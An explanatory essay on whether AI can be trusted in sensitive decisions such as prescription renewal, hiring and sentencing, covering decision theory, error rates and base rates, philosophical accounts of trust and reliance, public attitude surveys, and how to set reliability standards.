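# Trust in AI for sensitive decisions, and whether it can replace human judgment

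## What makes a decision sensitive and how a machine can take part in it

A sensitive decision is one about a particular person that can seriously affect their health, livelihood or liberty. A doctor renewing a prescription, a recruiter picking ten applicants out of four hundred and a judge sentencing an offender all make such decisions. People have long used formal aids to make them, such as checklists and point scores. Artificial intelligence (AI), which mostly means software that learns patterns from data, has expanded what these aids can do, and hospitals, employers and courts now use it at many stages, from opening a file to signing the final decision. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and identified 47 applications in which a machine-learned prediction about someone's future is used in a decision about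 that person. The eight they examined closely include tools for pre-trial release, child-protection investigations, hiring, lending and life insurance.

How much of a decision a machine can take over depends on what the decision consists of.

### Predicting, weighing, choosing

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) split a decision into prediction, judgment and action. They use "judgment" narrowly to mean finding out how good or bad each possible result would be. "Weighing" is a plainer word for this, since most people use "judgment" to mean the whole decision process.

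In their example, a bank sees a card payment that is either honest or fraudulent. Because the bank does not know which, it needs to know the probability of fraud and how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief. Software trained on past transactions can supply the probability, but the comparison has to come from somewhere else.

In symbols, the decider picks an action *x* without knowing the state of the world θ. The prediction gives P(θ | *s*), the probability of each state given the evidence *s*. The weighing gives *u*(*x*, θ), the value of taking action *x* when the state is θ. The decider chooses the *x* that maximizes the sum of P(θ | *s*) × *u*(*x*, θ) over all states.

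When the only choices are to act or to leave the person alone, and the person either has the condition or does not, the decision depends on a threshold probability. Let *p* be the probability that the person has the condition, *M* the harm of missing someone who has it, and *W* the harm of acting wrongly on someone who does not. Acting is better when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*W*, that is, when *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*). If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful intervention, the threshold is 10%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. Two hospitals that weigh these harms differently could therefore get the same 30% estimate from the same software for the same patient and make opposite decisions, without either being mistaken about the facts.

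In both lending and medicine, the best decision depends on more than the prediction. In the loan example of *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023), the best rule depends on the probability of repayment and on three other quantities unrelated to the prediction. Each antibiotic prescription harms everyone else by helping resistant bacteria spread. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) concludes that a society that gives this harm enough weight should accept fewer prescriptions even for some real bacterial infections, to reduce overprescribing. Predicting more accurately who has an infection does not settle how much weight is enough.

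Anyone who acts on an uncertain prediction accepts some chance of error, which philosophers call "inductive risk". *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) treats choosing how much of this risk to accept as an ethical decision. The paper also distinguishes normatively correct decisions, which fit the truth about a person, from epistemically correct ones, which the known facts about that person support. If a bank lends to someone with a 97% chance of repaying and she defaults, its decision was epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

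Suppose a patient asks for more blood-pressure tablets. The prediction is whether the drug still works for her and whether it is likely to cause a side effect or interact badly with another medicine. The weighing is between the harm of running out and the harm of three more months on the wrong dose. The choice is to renew, to ask for a blood test first, or to call her in. These parts are fairly easy to separate here, and most doctors and patients would probably weigh the harms in similar ways.

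Shortlisting is messier because part of the weighing comes before the prediction. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that an employer who wants software to find "good" candidates must first turn "good" into something measurable. There are usually many ways to do this, reasonable people disagree about them, and some disadvantage groups protected by discrimination law more than others. Predicting first-year sales will produce a different shortlist from predicting how long people stay. Whoever picks the target has therefore done some of the weighing, perhaps without noticing. Someone must still choose how many people to see, and whom.

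In sentencing, the obvious thing to predict is whether the offender will commit another crime. But a judge also has to consider what the offender deserves for what he has already done, what the victim suffered, and how much future risk should count relative to these. Much of this is not prediction, so even with a perfect prediction of reoffending, the judge would still have to choose between probation and prison and set the length of the term.

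### The marks of a sensitive decision

The most obvious sign that a decision is sensitive is the severity of its possible effects, which governments have tried to measure. Federal departments in Canada must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* for systems that make or support administrative decisions. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. The answers determine which of four levels a system receives, from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". Higher levels bring stricter requirements, including for human involvement. The questions on impact, which include effects on rights, health, economic interests and dignity, account for at most 52 of the 169 risk points, while questions about the data the system uses account for 55. The level therefore measures the risk of the whole project, of which a decision's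 possible effects on a person are only a part.

Irreversibility is separate from severity. An earlier version of the questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat described the lowest level as "reversible and brief" and the highest as "irreversible and perpetual". A pharmacy can correct a wrongly refused renewal the next morning if the patient complains in time, but nobody can give back six months in prison. Wrongly rejecting a job application seems mild by comparison, but the mistake is hard to undo once someone else has the job, and the applicant seldom learns of it.

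Power also makes a decision sensitive. The institution usually holds the file, knows the rules and can wait, while the person on the other side may not know which facts counted. It also matters whether that person can go elsewhere. A patient can often ask another doctor, and an applicant can try another employer (unless that employer screens with the same software), but a defendant cannot choose another court. A Dutch case shows both problems. Wang and colleagues recount that in 2013 the state deployed an algorithm to detect welfare fraud, and it wrongly labelled 30,000 parents as fraudsters. Many of the decisions rested on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse and no other government to which they could take their claims.

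The last mark of a sensitive decision is that people disagree about what would count as a good result. One proposed formula for allocating donor kidneys, the LYFT score (Life Years from Transplant), used a prediction of how long each patient would live after the operation. Someone could accept all of those predictions and still deny that kidneys should go to the patients who would gain the most years of life. When this kind of disagreement is deep, even a complete record of outcomes cannot settle who decided well.

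Decisions have these marks in different combinations. Sentencing has all of them. Mistakes in a routine renewal can have severe consequences, but most can be corrected, and few people disagree about the aim. In shortlisting, disagreement about what "good" means may be the largest part of the problem.

### Four modes of use

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* broadly defines what counts as a machine taking part in a decision. It includes producing a summary that an officer reads while deciding on a benefit, producing a score or recommendation, and making a decision that an officer then reviews. It excludes applying a rule that needs no judgment, such as a legal minimum age of 18. It helps to separate four modes of participation within this range.

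In decision support, a machine provides information or recommends an action, and a person decides. COMPAS, a risk score that US judges use in deciding on release before trial, only provides information. In a Utah pilot, an AI system recommends prescription renewals, and doctors review every one during the first phase, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026).

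In an automatic decision with review, the output takes effect by itself, and a person can check and reverse it. Banks commonly handle suspicious card payments this way. The software refuses the payment at the till, and the customer calls to have an employee release it. In an automatic decision without review, nobody looks at the case. Upstart, a US lending platform, claims that over 75% of its loan decisions are fully automated.

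A recommendation and an automatic decision can look similar when a person is involved in both. A practical test is to ask what happens if that person does nothing. The machine has only recommended a drug if no tablets leave the pharmacy until the doctor approves, but it has decided to refuse a payment if the payment stays refused until an employee steps in.

A system can change modes over its life. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a plan for doctors to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and for the software to handle later ones alone. A system can also work in different modes for different people. If a résumé-screening tool passes forty applicants to a recruiter and drops the rest, a person decides only about those forty. The tool rejected the others automatically, even though the employer can truthfully claim that a person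 does the hiring.

### Counting errors

However a machine takes part in a decision, someone has to ask how often it is wrong, and in which direction. In a group of 1,000 people where 50 have some condition, the base rate, or share of the group with the condition, is 5%. A test flags some of the 1,000 and not the others.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. At 90% sensitivity, the test flags 45 of the 50 and misses 5 (false negatives). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. At 90% specificity, the test clears 855 of the 950 and wrongly flags 95 (false positives). In all, the test flags 140 people, of whom 45, or about 32%, have the condition. This share is called the positive predictive value, and a patient who has been flagged wants to know it because it is their chance of having the condition.

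Now give the same test to 1,000 people of whom half have the condition.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 50 | 500 |
| Found (true positives) | 45 | 450 |
| Missed (false negatives) | 5 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives) | 95 | 50 |
| Rightly left alone (true negatives) | 855 | 450 |
| Positive predictive value | 45 of 140, or 32% | 450 of 500, or 90% |

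Nothing about the test has changed. In the low-risk group there are simply so many healthy people that a small share of them outnumbers the sick. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

They add that sensitivity and specificity are roughly stable from one population to the next, though in practice these can shift as well. A seller could describe the test as "90% accurate" in both columns. (In the low-risk group, a procedure that flagged nobody would be right about 950 people out of 1,000, and so more accurate still.)

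When a condition is rare, small differences in specificity have a large effect on the positive predictive value. At a base rate of 5%, lowering the specificity from 90% to 80% reduces the positive predictive value to 19%, as *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* works out for a similar test. Hospitals face this problem with early warning scores, which are meant to pick out patients who are about to get worse, because few patients are in that state at any moment. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* considers two imaginary scores that are far better than most real ones. Both have 99% sensitivity, but one has 99% specificity and the other 96%. At a base rate of 2%, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 67% for the first and 34% for the second.

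Whether a positive predictive value of 32% is too low depends on the weights given to a miss and to acting wrongly. By the threshold worked out earlier, acting on all 140 flagged people makes sense if a miss is more than about twice as bad as acting wrongly. That judgment is easy to accept when acting means a second blood test, but far fewer people would accept it when acting means detention.

Most tests also have an adjustable cutoff. Monaghan and colleagues use data on 2,162 men who had biopsies for prostate cancer. With the cutoff on a blood-based measure set at 0.08, the test would have found 489 of the 499 significant cancers, but it would also have sent 1,400 of the 1,663 other men for a biopsy. Raising the cutoff to 0.15 lifts specificity from 16% to 57% and lowers sensitivity from 98% to 72%. Whoever chooses the higher cutoff is accepting more missed cancers in return for fewer needless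 biopsies, without making the measure itself any better.

Many tools give a probability instead of a flag, and these can also be judged on calibration. A tool is calibrated if, among the people to whom it assigns 30%, about 30 in 100 have the condition. In the group with the 5% base rate, a calibrated tool that knew only the test result would assign 32% to a flagged person and 0.6% to anyone else. Those numbers would be badly wrong in the group with the 50% base rate, where 90% of flagged people have the condition.

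Real tools have erred in the opposite direction. The Public Safety Assessment, which US courts use before trial, draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and Wang and colleagues report that its risk thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people. Even good calibration is not enough, because a tool that assigned 5% to everyone in the low-risk group would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell them apart.

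### Scoring tools and language models

All these measures work only if the output is a flag or a number that someone can later check against a definite outcome. The older scoring tools fit this description well. Such a tool takes facts about a person and estimates one thing, which its developer chose in advance and which is often a stand-in for what the user cares about. ImpactPro, a tool for choosing patients for extra care, estimated future healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Costs turned out to be a poor guide to need, partly because people with less access to care have lower bills.

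At the time, Agrawal and colleagues could say that recent advances in AI were all advances in prediction, and they assumed in their model that only humans can do the weighing. Current language models fit this description less well. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, and it answers in ordinary language. It can read a whole file, summarise it, recommend a course of action, give reasons and reply to objections. It can also collect evidence itself. The Utah system, for example, asks the patient clinical questions before it renews a prescription (Semafor, *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions*, 2026).

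A language model asked whether to renew a prescription can answer "yes" and add a paragraph of explanation. That one answer combines prediction, weighing and choice, and quite possibly nobody has written down how bad a miss is compared with a needless delay. The model generates the explanation too, and it may not describe what produced the "yes". Errors are also harder to count. An evaluator can put yes-or-no recommendations into a table like the one above if there is an agreed standard for the right answer. But if the model summarises a patient's history and leaves out an old allergy, someone has to decide which omissions matter, and for which patients, before anyone can count that as an error.

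## Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A doctor who reads a language model's summary of a patient's history without opening the file is relying on that summary. Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform as needed. People rely on tools, on each other and on natural events. Ferrario's *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions ticket sellers, microwave doors and the tide. Reliance can also be reluctant. In an example from Viehoff's *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), someone running from a tiger may rely on a shaky bridge without trusting it.

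It is harder to say whether the doctor also trusts the summary. On most accounts, trust is reliance plus some further attitude, and this attitude explains why people feel betrayed when trust fails but only disappointed when reliance does. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities in a person or thing that make someone's trust or reliance well placed.

### What trust adds to reliance

Much of the modern debate starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's article "Trust and Antitrust" (1986). Baier pointed out that people can rely on each other without trust. Her best-known example is Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours in Königsberg reputedly relied on the walk he took at the same time every day. If he had missed a walk, he would have disrupted their routine but not betrayed them. For Baier, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill and accepting "vulnerability to another's possible but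 not expected ill will".

If trust requires goodwill, people can rely on a ladder but cannot trust it, because it may break but has no goodwill to withdraw. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) describes a climber whose colleague, Jessie, holds an old, rickety ladder. The climber relies on both, but only Jessie could let go on purpose. A patient likewise expects a doctor to care what happens to him. A thermometer has no goodwill, and neither does a diagnostic system, even though it may be far more complicated.

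Trusting someone is not quite the same as relying on their goodwill, though. The philosopher Richard Holton pointed out that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. And a patient can trust a surgeon who plainly dislikes him, as long as he thinks she will do her job properly.

Katherine Hawley's account deals with the surgeon better. On her view, we trust people to do something when we believe they have a commitment to do it and we rely on them to keep it. We distrust them when we believe they have the commitment but do not rely on them to keep it. Neither attitude fits where there is no commitment. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) gives the example of a patient who neither trusts nor distrusts his doctor to repair his car.

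Understanding trust in terms of commitments suits sensitive decisions well, because doctors and judges take on duties with their jobs, and nobody has to guess at their feelings. A diagnostic system has no more commitments than a ladder or a thermometer, but the organizations behind it usually do. The manufacturer has claimed a certain accuracy for a certain use, and ideally the hospital has committed to checking that claim.

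Neither account provides a way to decide when to trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be well-placed trust, not simply more trust. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, and a campaign to raise public trust in psychiatrists would only have made their position worse. The opposite mistake is also common, as when a prejudiced patient refuses to believe a competent doctor.

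O'Neill's point applies to all four examples, whatever one thinks about goodwill. The climber can look at the rungs, and a nurse can compare the thermometer with a second one. A patient can check that the doctor has a licence. Somebody needs to have counted the diagnostic system's errors on patients like those it will be used to diagnose.

### The argument that nobody can trust AI

Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust* (2020), argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Durán and Pozzi set out his reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

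1. Trust is reliance plus an expectation about the other party, either that goodwill will move it or that it will honour an obligation.
2. Only something with motives can have goodwill, and only something that can bear responsibility can have an obligation.
3. AI systems have no motives and cannot bear responsibility.
4. So nobody can correctly trust an AI system in either of these senses.
5. In a third sense, trust is just a calculation that the other party will probably perform. People can make this calculation about AI, but they can make it about a ladder too, and it does not explain why a breach of trust feels like betrayal. It is only reliance.
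6. So people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Zanotti and colleagues explain that, on this argument, an AI system can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy, just as a number cannot have a colour. Ryan would therefore replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop it. Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission expert group behind the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, called the document's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense".

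Few of the replies claim that present systems have motives. Starke and colleagues (2022) come closest, crediting AI with a minimal kind of agency. They compare it to the Berlin key, which helps get doors locked because its owner cannot take it out of the lock without locking the door. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency can support the expectations that come with trust. Their doubt seems reasonable, since people do not think a key has obligations to them.

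A more common reply is that people who say they trust an AI system are trusting the people and institutions behind it. Margit Sutrop (2019) holds this view outright. In Philip Nickel's (2022) subtler version, a doctor gives the system discretion over part of her work and expects it to function as it should, while its designers are morally obliged to make sure that it does. The general view fits most patients, who have never seen the software but know which hospital they are in. Durán and Pozzi object that designers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do. This objection seems less damaging than it sounds, because a hospital can commit to watching for unforeseen errors, much as it does for drug side effects.

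Others argue that people can trust things as well as other people. For the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2022), to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will come through. In this sense, a climber can trust a rope or even the ground, and people can trust a diagnostic system as well as a doctor. A drawback of this definition is that it counts Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk, as trusting him rather than merely relying on him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

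Viehoff compares "agential" accounts of trust, like Baier's and Hawley's, with "non-agential" ones, like Nguyen's, by asking what a concept of trust is useful for. Such a concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, explain the feelings that follow a breach of trust, and account for distrust. Viehoff finds neither kind of account clearly better, provided that everyone knows which concept they are using.

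The case for non-agential trust is weakest in its account of betrayal. Viehoff observes that a lecturer feels only slightly annoyed when a student misses an online appointment, while a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something worse than disappointment. On this view, both cases share with real betrayal the sudden reversal of a settled expectation. But a patient who learns that her doctor lied to her feels more than surprise, and the view leaves out the part of her reaction that Baier and Hawley were trying to explain.

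Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" by looking first at what it is used for. The European guidelines list seven requirements, among them human oversight, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination and accountability. Accuracy falls under just one of the seven, "technical robustness and safety". In tests, software that detects skin cancer has matched or beaten human specialists, yet some of these programs have done significantly worse on dark skin. They argue that "reliable" is too narrow a word for everything people need from such software. They propose separate notions of trust in people and trust in AI that share a common core. Both start from reliability, require some ethical assurance beyond it, and matter where someone is vulnerable.

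This gap narrows if reliability includes how evenly a system performs across groups in actual use, because the skin-cancer software would then fail on reliability alone. Oversight and accountability would still fall outside reliability. But a friend's goodwill is an assurance because it affects what she does, while a fairness requirement assures nobody unless someone tests for it and enforces it, so the assurance again depends on the people behind the system.

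In earlier work with two colleagues, Ferrario described the simplest form of trust in AI as relying on a system without monitoring it. Durán and Pozzi ask why that is more than reliance, since people often rely on things they never check. In the 2025 paper, Ferrario treats trust as a measure of how efficient someone's reliance is, and no longer as a separate relation that competes with reliance. There is therefore some trust wherever there is reliance. The reliance must first be appropriate, which one can judge from how well the person and the system perform together. It is efficient if the person puts little effort into checking or has strong confidence in the system's reliability. A radiologist who rereads every scan still relies on her software, but with much less trust than one who rereads one in twenty. Ferrario also thinks this reliance should be based on what the system can objectively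 do.

An advantage of this account is that researchers can measure what it describes. Ferrario notes that experiments on trust in AI have produced no consistent body of evidence, partly because researchers lack a shared concept of trust. The account does not explain betrayal, and Ferrario accepts that some scholars will always want a richer notion of trust, especially as language models become more persuasive. Durán and Pozzi conclude that each position has its own weaknesses, and they do not choose between them. They also conclude that everyone who defends trust in AI accepts that it requires some form of reliability.

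Ryan and his critics would ask for much the same evidence before a hospital bought a diagnostic system, so the choice between the words "trust" and "reliance" matters little to that decision. It matters more once the system is in use. Joanna Bryson (2018) warns that companies could blame a "trusted" system for their own failures, which would obscure who is responsible. DeCamp and Tilburt (2019) fear that talk of trusting AI will weaken the deeper trust that patients place in doctors. Viehoff thinks such dangers arise when people mix the two concepts, saying they "trust" machines while still expecting them to have the responsiveness of a person. A reviewer who thinks of a system as a trusted colleague may also check it less than she should.

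Viehoff also thinks critics of "trustworthy AI" have overlooked a problem with their own position. If nobody can trust a machine, nobody can distrust one either. An applicant who says she distrusts the software that screened her out would then be making a conceptual mistake, even though she may have a very good point about the software. It is probably clearest to say that one relies on the machine and to name the people one trusts to look after it. But the employer should still answer the applicant's complaint if she says "distrust".

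### Trustworthy for what, where and for whom

People and tools are trustworthy only for particular tasks. A good doctor may be a terrible mechanic. ImpactPro's cost predictions could have been quite useful for planning a budget while misleading someone looking for the sickest patients.

The setting matters as much as the task, because the base rate of a condition affects how often a test's flags are right. A clinic with good reason to act on every flag in a high-risk group would need a separate reason to do so in a low-risk group.

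Whether trust is warranted also depends on who is trusting. If a skin-cancer program works well on light skin and badly on dark skin, patients with light skin have more reason to rely on it. People also want different things from the same system. An employer may want a screening tool to cut four hundred applications to forty without losing too many good candidates. An applicant wants not to be rejected for something irrelevant to the job, and a tool that meets the employer's goal can still reject her for that reason.

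*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) treats trust in an AI system as "contractual": the user believes that the system will keep to a particular contract, and accepts a risk on that basis. A contract here is any statement of what the system will do, whether or not it is legally binding, such as "this software will flag at least 90% of patients with sepsis on this ward, in every age group". The system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it, so it may be trustworthy under one contract and not under another. A buyer therefore learns very little from a seller who calls a product trustworthy without stating the contract.

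They add that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the software meets the 90% standard and two doctors on the ward believe that it does, one because she has read the results of a local trial and the other because he likes how confident the alerts sound. Both beliefs are true, but only the first doctor's trust is warranted. If an update lowers the sensitivity to 60% and the ward repeats the trial, the first doctor will lose her trust, while the second will keep his as long as the alerts sound the same.

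The second doctor trusts a trustworthy system for a bad reason, and the same reason would lead him to trust an untrustworthy one. His mistake is easy to miss because nothing has gone wrong yet. Similarly, a doctor who rejects the software because she dislikes its manufacturer would be right only by luck if it turned out to be untrustworthy.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when the user can follow the system's reasoning and finds that it agrees with good human reasoning, and extrinsic when it rests on evidence about how the system behaves, such as a trial. Patients can seldom examine the reasoning or the evidence directly. They depend on someone else to do it, so their trust in the system can be no better placed than their trust in whoever examined it.

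### What people accept

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues surveyed 777 people in the United States for *People can change, and patterns can be broken* (2026), using the recruitment site Prolific between April and August 2025. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four scenarios: setting a medical insurance premium, screening a job applicant, setting the length of a prison sentence or setting a mortgage rate. Participants rated human and automated decision-making on a five-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable". The table shows the share who gave a rating on the acceptable side.

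| Scenario | Human decision-making | Automated decision-making |
|---|---|---|
| Job application | 75.8% | 44.3% |
| Mortgage | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Medical insurance | 49% | 48% |
| Prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |

The preference for people was statistically significant in every case except insurance. It was strong for jobs and mortgages but weak for prison sentences, where fewer than half accepted the decision even when a person made it. The scenarios gave the decision to a "Company A", even in the sentencing case, and participants wrote about its "employees". Some may therefore have objected to a company setting prison terms rather than to human judgment.

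Participants valued people for noticing circumstances that data leave out, such as a gig worker's short credit history, and machines for their speed and freedom from emotion. They worried about bias in both.

Bosri and colleagues then asked participants to choose between pairs of desirable qualities. When fairness competed with accuracy, most chose accuracy: 80% in the prison scenario, 78% in insurance, 75% for mortgages and 68% for jobs. These results are weak evidence that the public does not mind discrimination, because the options described bias as favouring brunettes. Hair colour of this kind has no history of serious disadvantage, and the researchers deliberately chose the mild word "favouring". They acknowledge that other wordings might produce other answers.

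Preferences also changed with the setting. When participants weighed fairness against keeping secret whose data had trained the system, 76% put fairness first for jobs and 63% for prison sentences, but 60% put privacy first for mortgages. The participants all lived in one country and judged hypothetical cases, so the exact percentages matter less than the variation between scenarios.

This variation predates the wide use of language models. Three well-known sets of experiments from 2019 seem at first to contradict each other. Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* that lay people gave more weight to advice on numerical estimates when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* that people trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and that describing a task as more objective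 raised their trust. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* that patients were reluctant to use automated care even when it performed as well as a doctor, because they believed a machine would neglect what was unique about them.

The results are compatible if people think algorithms are good at calculation but bad at judging individual cases. Someone could happily accept a computer's estimate of next year's sales and still want a doctor to examine her mole. Many of the free-text answers that Bosri and colleagues collected about loans and criminal sentencing contain the same complaint that Longoni's patients made.

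None of these attitudes measures trustworthiness. The 44.3% who accepted automated job screening were rating a kind of decision-making before considering any trade-offs, so the figure would be the same for an excellent tool and a useless one. Castelo and colleagues changed people's trust by describing the task differently, which doesn't affect the algorithm's error rate. By the causal test of Jacovi and colleagues, trust that depends on the description rather than the algorithm's performance is unwarranted, even when it happens to be correct.

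Attitudes still matter to institutions. Patients who expect a machine to ignore them may stay away, and people may have good reasons, unrelated to accuracy, for wanting a human to decide. Their distrust of the machine may also be justified. In the prison scenario, participants from minority groups rated automated decisions as less acceptable than other participants did. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.045) and was one of several such comparisons, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, these participants' distrust could be justified, and counting a sentencing tool's errors separately for each group would show whether it is.

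## Reliability and how to set the standard for it

To judge whether a sentencing tool is accurate enough to use, someone must first decide how bad each kind of error is, even if every error has been counted.

### What each error costs

Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Written with these costs, the rule given earlier is to act on someone who has the condition with probability *p* when

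*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle behind this rule, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

If a missed disease is 20 times as bad as a needless referral, a doctor should refer any patient whose risk is above 1/21, or about 5%. If a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a wrongful release, a judge should detain a defendant only when the risk is above 10/11, or about 91%.

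The rule also works backwards, so the weights can be calculated from a threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. He treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as a needless biopsy. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, uses a 3% risk threshold for urgently referring adults with suspected cancer. That implies a ratio of about 32 to 1. Few of the recommendations in its previous guideline corresponded to a risk below 5%, or 19 to 1. NICE lowered the threshold to improve diagnosis, after considering the financial cost and clinical downsides of referring more people.

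This simple form of the rule assumes that correct decisions do no harm. That is roughly true of a referral that finds a cancer, but jail also harms the person who would have committed a crime. Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, asked people to imagine being both the detainee and the victim and to compare the two harms. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. They also argue that the detainee's suffering must count in full, because the law forbids punishment before trial. If detention does harm *D* to every detainee and each crime it prevents would have done harm *V*, then it is worthwhile only when *p* > *D*/*V*. By the median respondent's ratings, *p* would have to reach 100% to justify a month in jail to prevent an aggravated assault. In one study of COMPAS, even the highest-risk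 group had a 2.5% chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail forty such people for a month to expect to prevent one offence.

The probabilities also have to be calibrated. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that a score that only ranks people is not enough. If a tool ranks defendants perfectly but reports a 30% risk as 95%, a judge who applies the 91% threshold will detain people she should release.

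Costs can also reverse a comparison between a machine and a person. This table uses invented figures for 1,000 people with a base rate of 5%, and the machine has the same error rates as the test discussed earlier. The last column shows what happens if nobody is flagged.

| | Machine | Human | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 38 | 0 |
| Total errors | 100 | 48 | 50 |
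| Cost if a miss costs 20 and a false alarm 1 | 195 | 238 | 1,000 |
| Cost if a miss costs 1 and a false alarm 10 | 955 | 390 | 50 |

The human makes fewer than half as many errors as the machine. However, the machine misses 5 fewer people and wrongly flags 57 more, so it is the better choice only if a miss is more than 11.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the machine has the lower weighted error total, at 195 compared with 238 for the human. If a false alarm is instead 10 times as bad as a miss, the total is 955 for the machine and 390 for the human.

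With the second set of costs, though, flagging nobody is far better than using either the machine or the human. The threshold is then 91%, but only 40 of the human's 78 flags, about 51%, are correct. Someone who only compared the machine with the human would miss this.

### The comparator

Developers can compare their software with the average practitioner, the best one or no service at all, and it may do well by one standard and badly by another. For the person affected, the relevant comparison is with what would otherwise happen to her. Software that is only better than the average doctor could greatly improve care for someone whose nearest doctor is mediocre, but a patient who already sees an excellent specialist is worse off if her hospital switches to it.

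The case for AI prescription renewals in Utah depends partly on comparing them with no service at all. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) mentions cost and provider shortages as obstacles for patients who need a renewal. If a patient would otherwise run out of blood-pressure tablets, software somewhat worse than a careful doctor might still help her. But this argument requires evidence that the patients who use the system would otherwise go without a renewal. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy acknowledged on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

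Comparing software with no service can also justify too much. A clinic that installs cheap software because it has too few doctors may stop trying to hire more. Patients who could have had a doctor in a few years would have only the software, and the clinic could still claim that it was better than nothing.

An AI system and whatever it is compared with should be tested on the same cases. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, gave doctors and five language models written medical cases. For each case they asked whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, and needed a test or referral. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of three doctors. On the original wording, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the doctors 90.5%. The doctors' own answers seem to have been among the three votes, which would raise their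 score. If the majority was wrong about a patient, a model that was right would be marked wrong.

Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did. That would be sensible if the extra visits caught more illnesses and missing an illness were bad enough. But in some conditions one model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, both recommended more unnecessary care and missed more patients who needed care, which is worse no matter how the two errors are weighted.

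### Outcomes that nobody sees

Reliability is easiest to establish when the truth comes out later regardless of the decision. Medicine often comes close to this, because a cancer that a test missed will usually cause symptoms eventually. In sentencing, no later event can show that four years was the right term and three was not. Even when a question has a definite answer, the decision can prevent anyone from learning it. If a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released.

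If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. This is called the selective labels problem, because the outcomes (or "labels") needed to test a prediction exist only for people who received a certain decision. Employers face it too, since they never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. It also affects medicine. The prostate-cancer figures given earlier, for example, come only from men who had a biopsy.

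Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police later arrest 70 of those released. If none of the 300 detained defendants would have been arrested, the rate for the whole group is 7%. If all of them would have been, it is 37%. A judge may have detained someone because of a threat she heard in the courtroom, which the file does not mention, so it is risky to narrow this range by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with similar files. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such private information makes both the predictions and the evaluations of them misleading.

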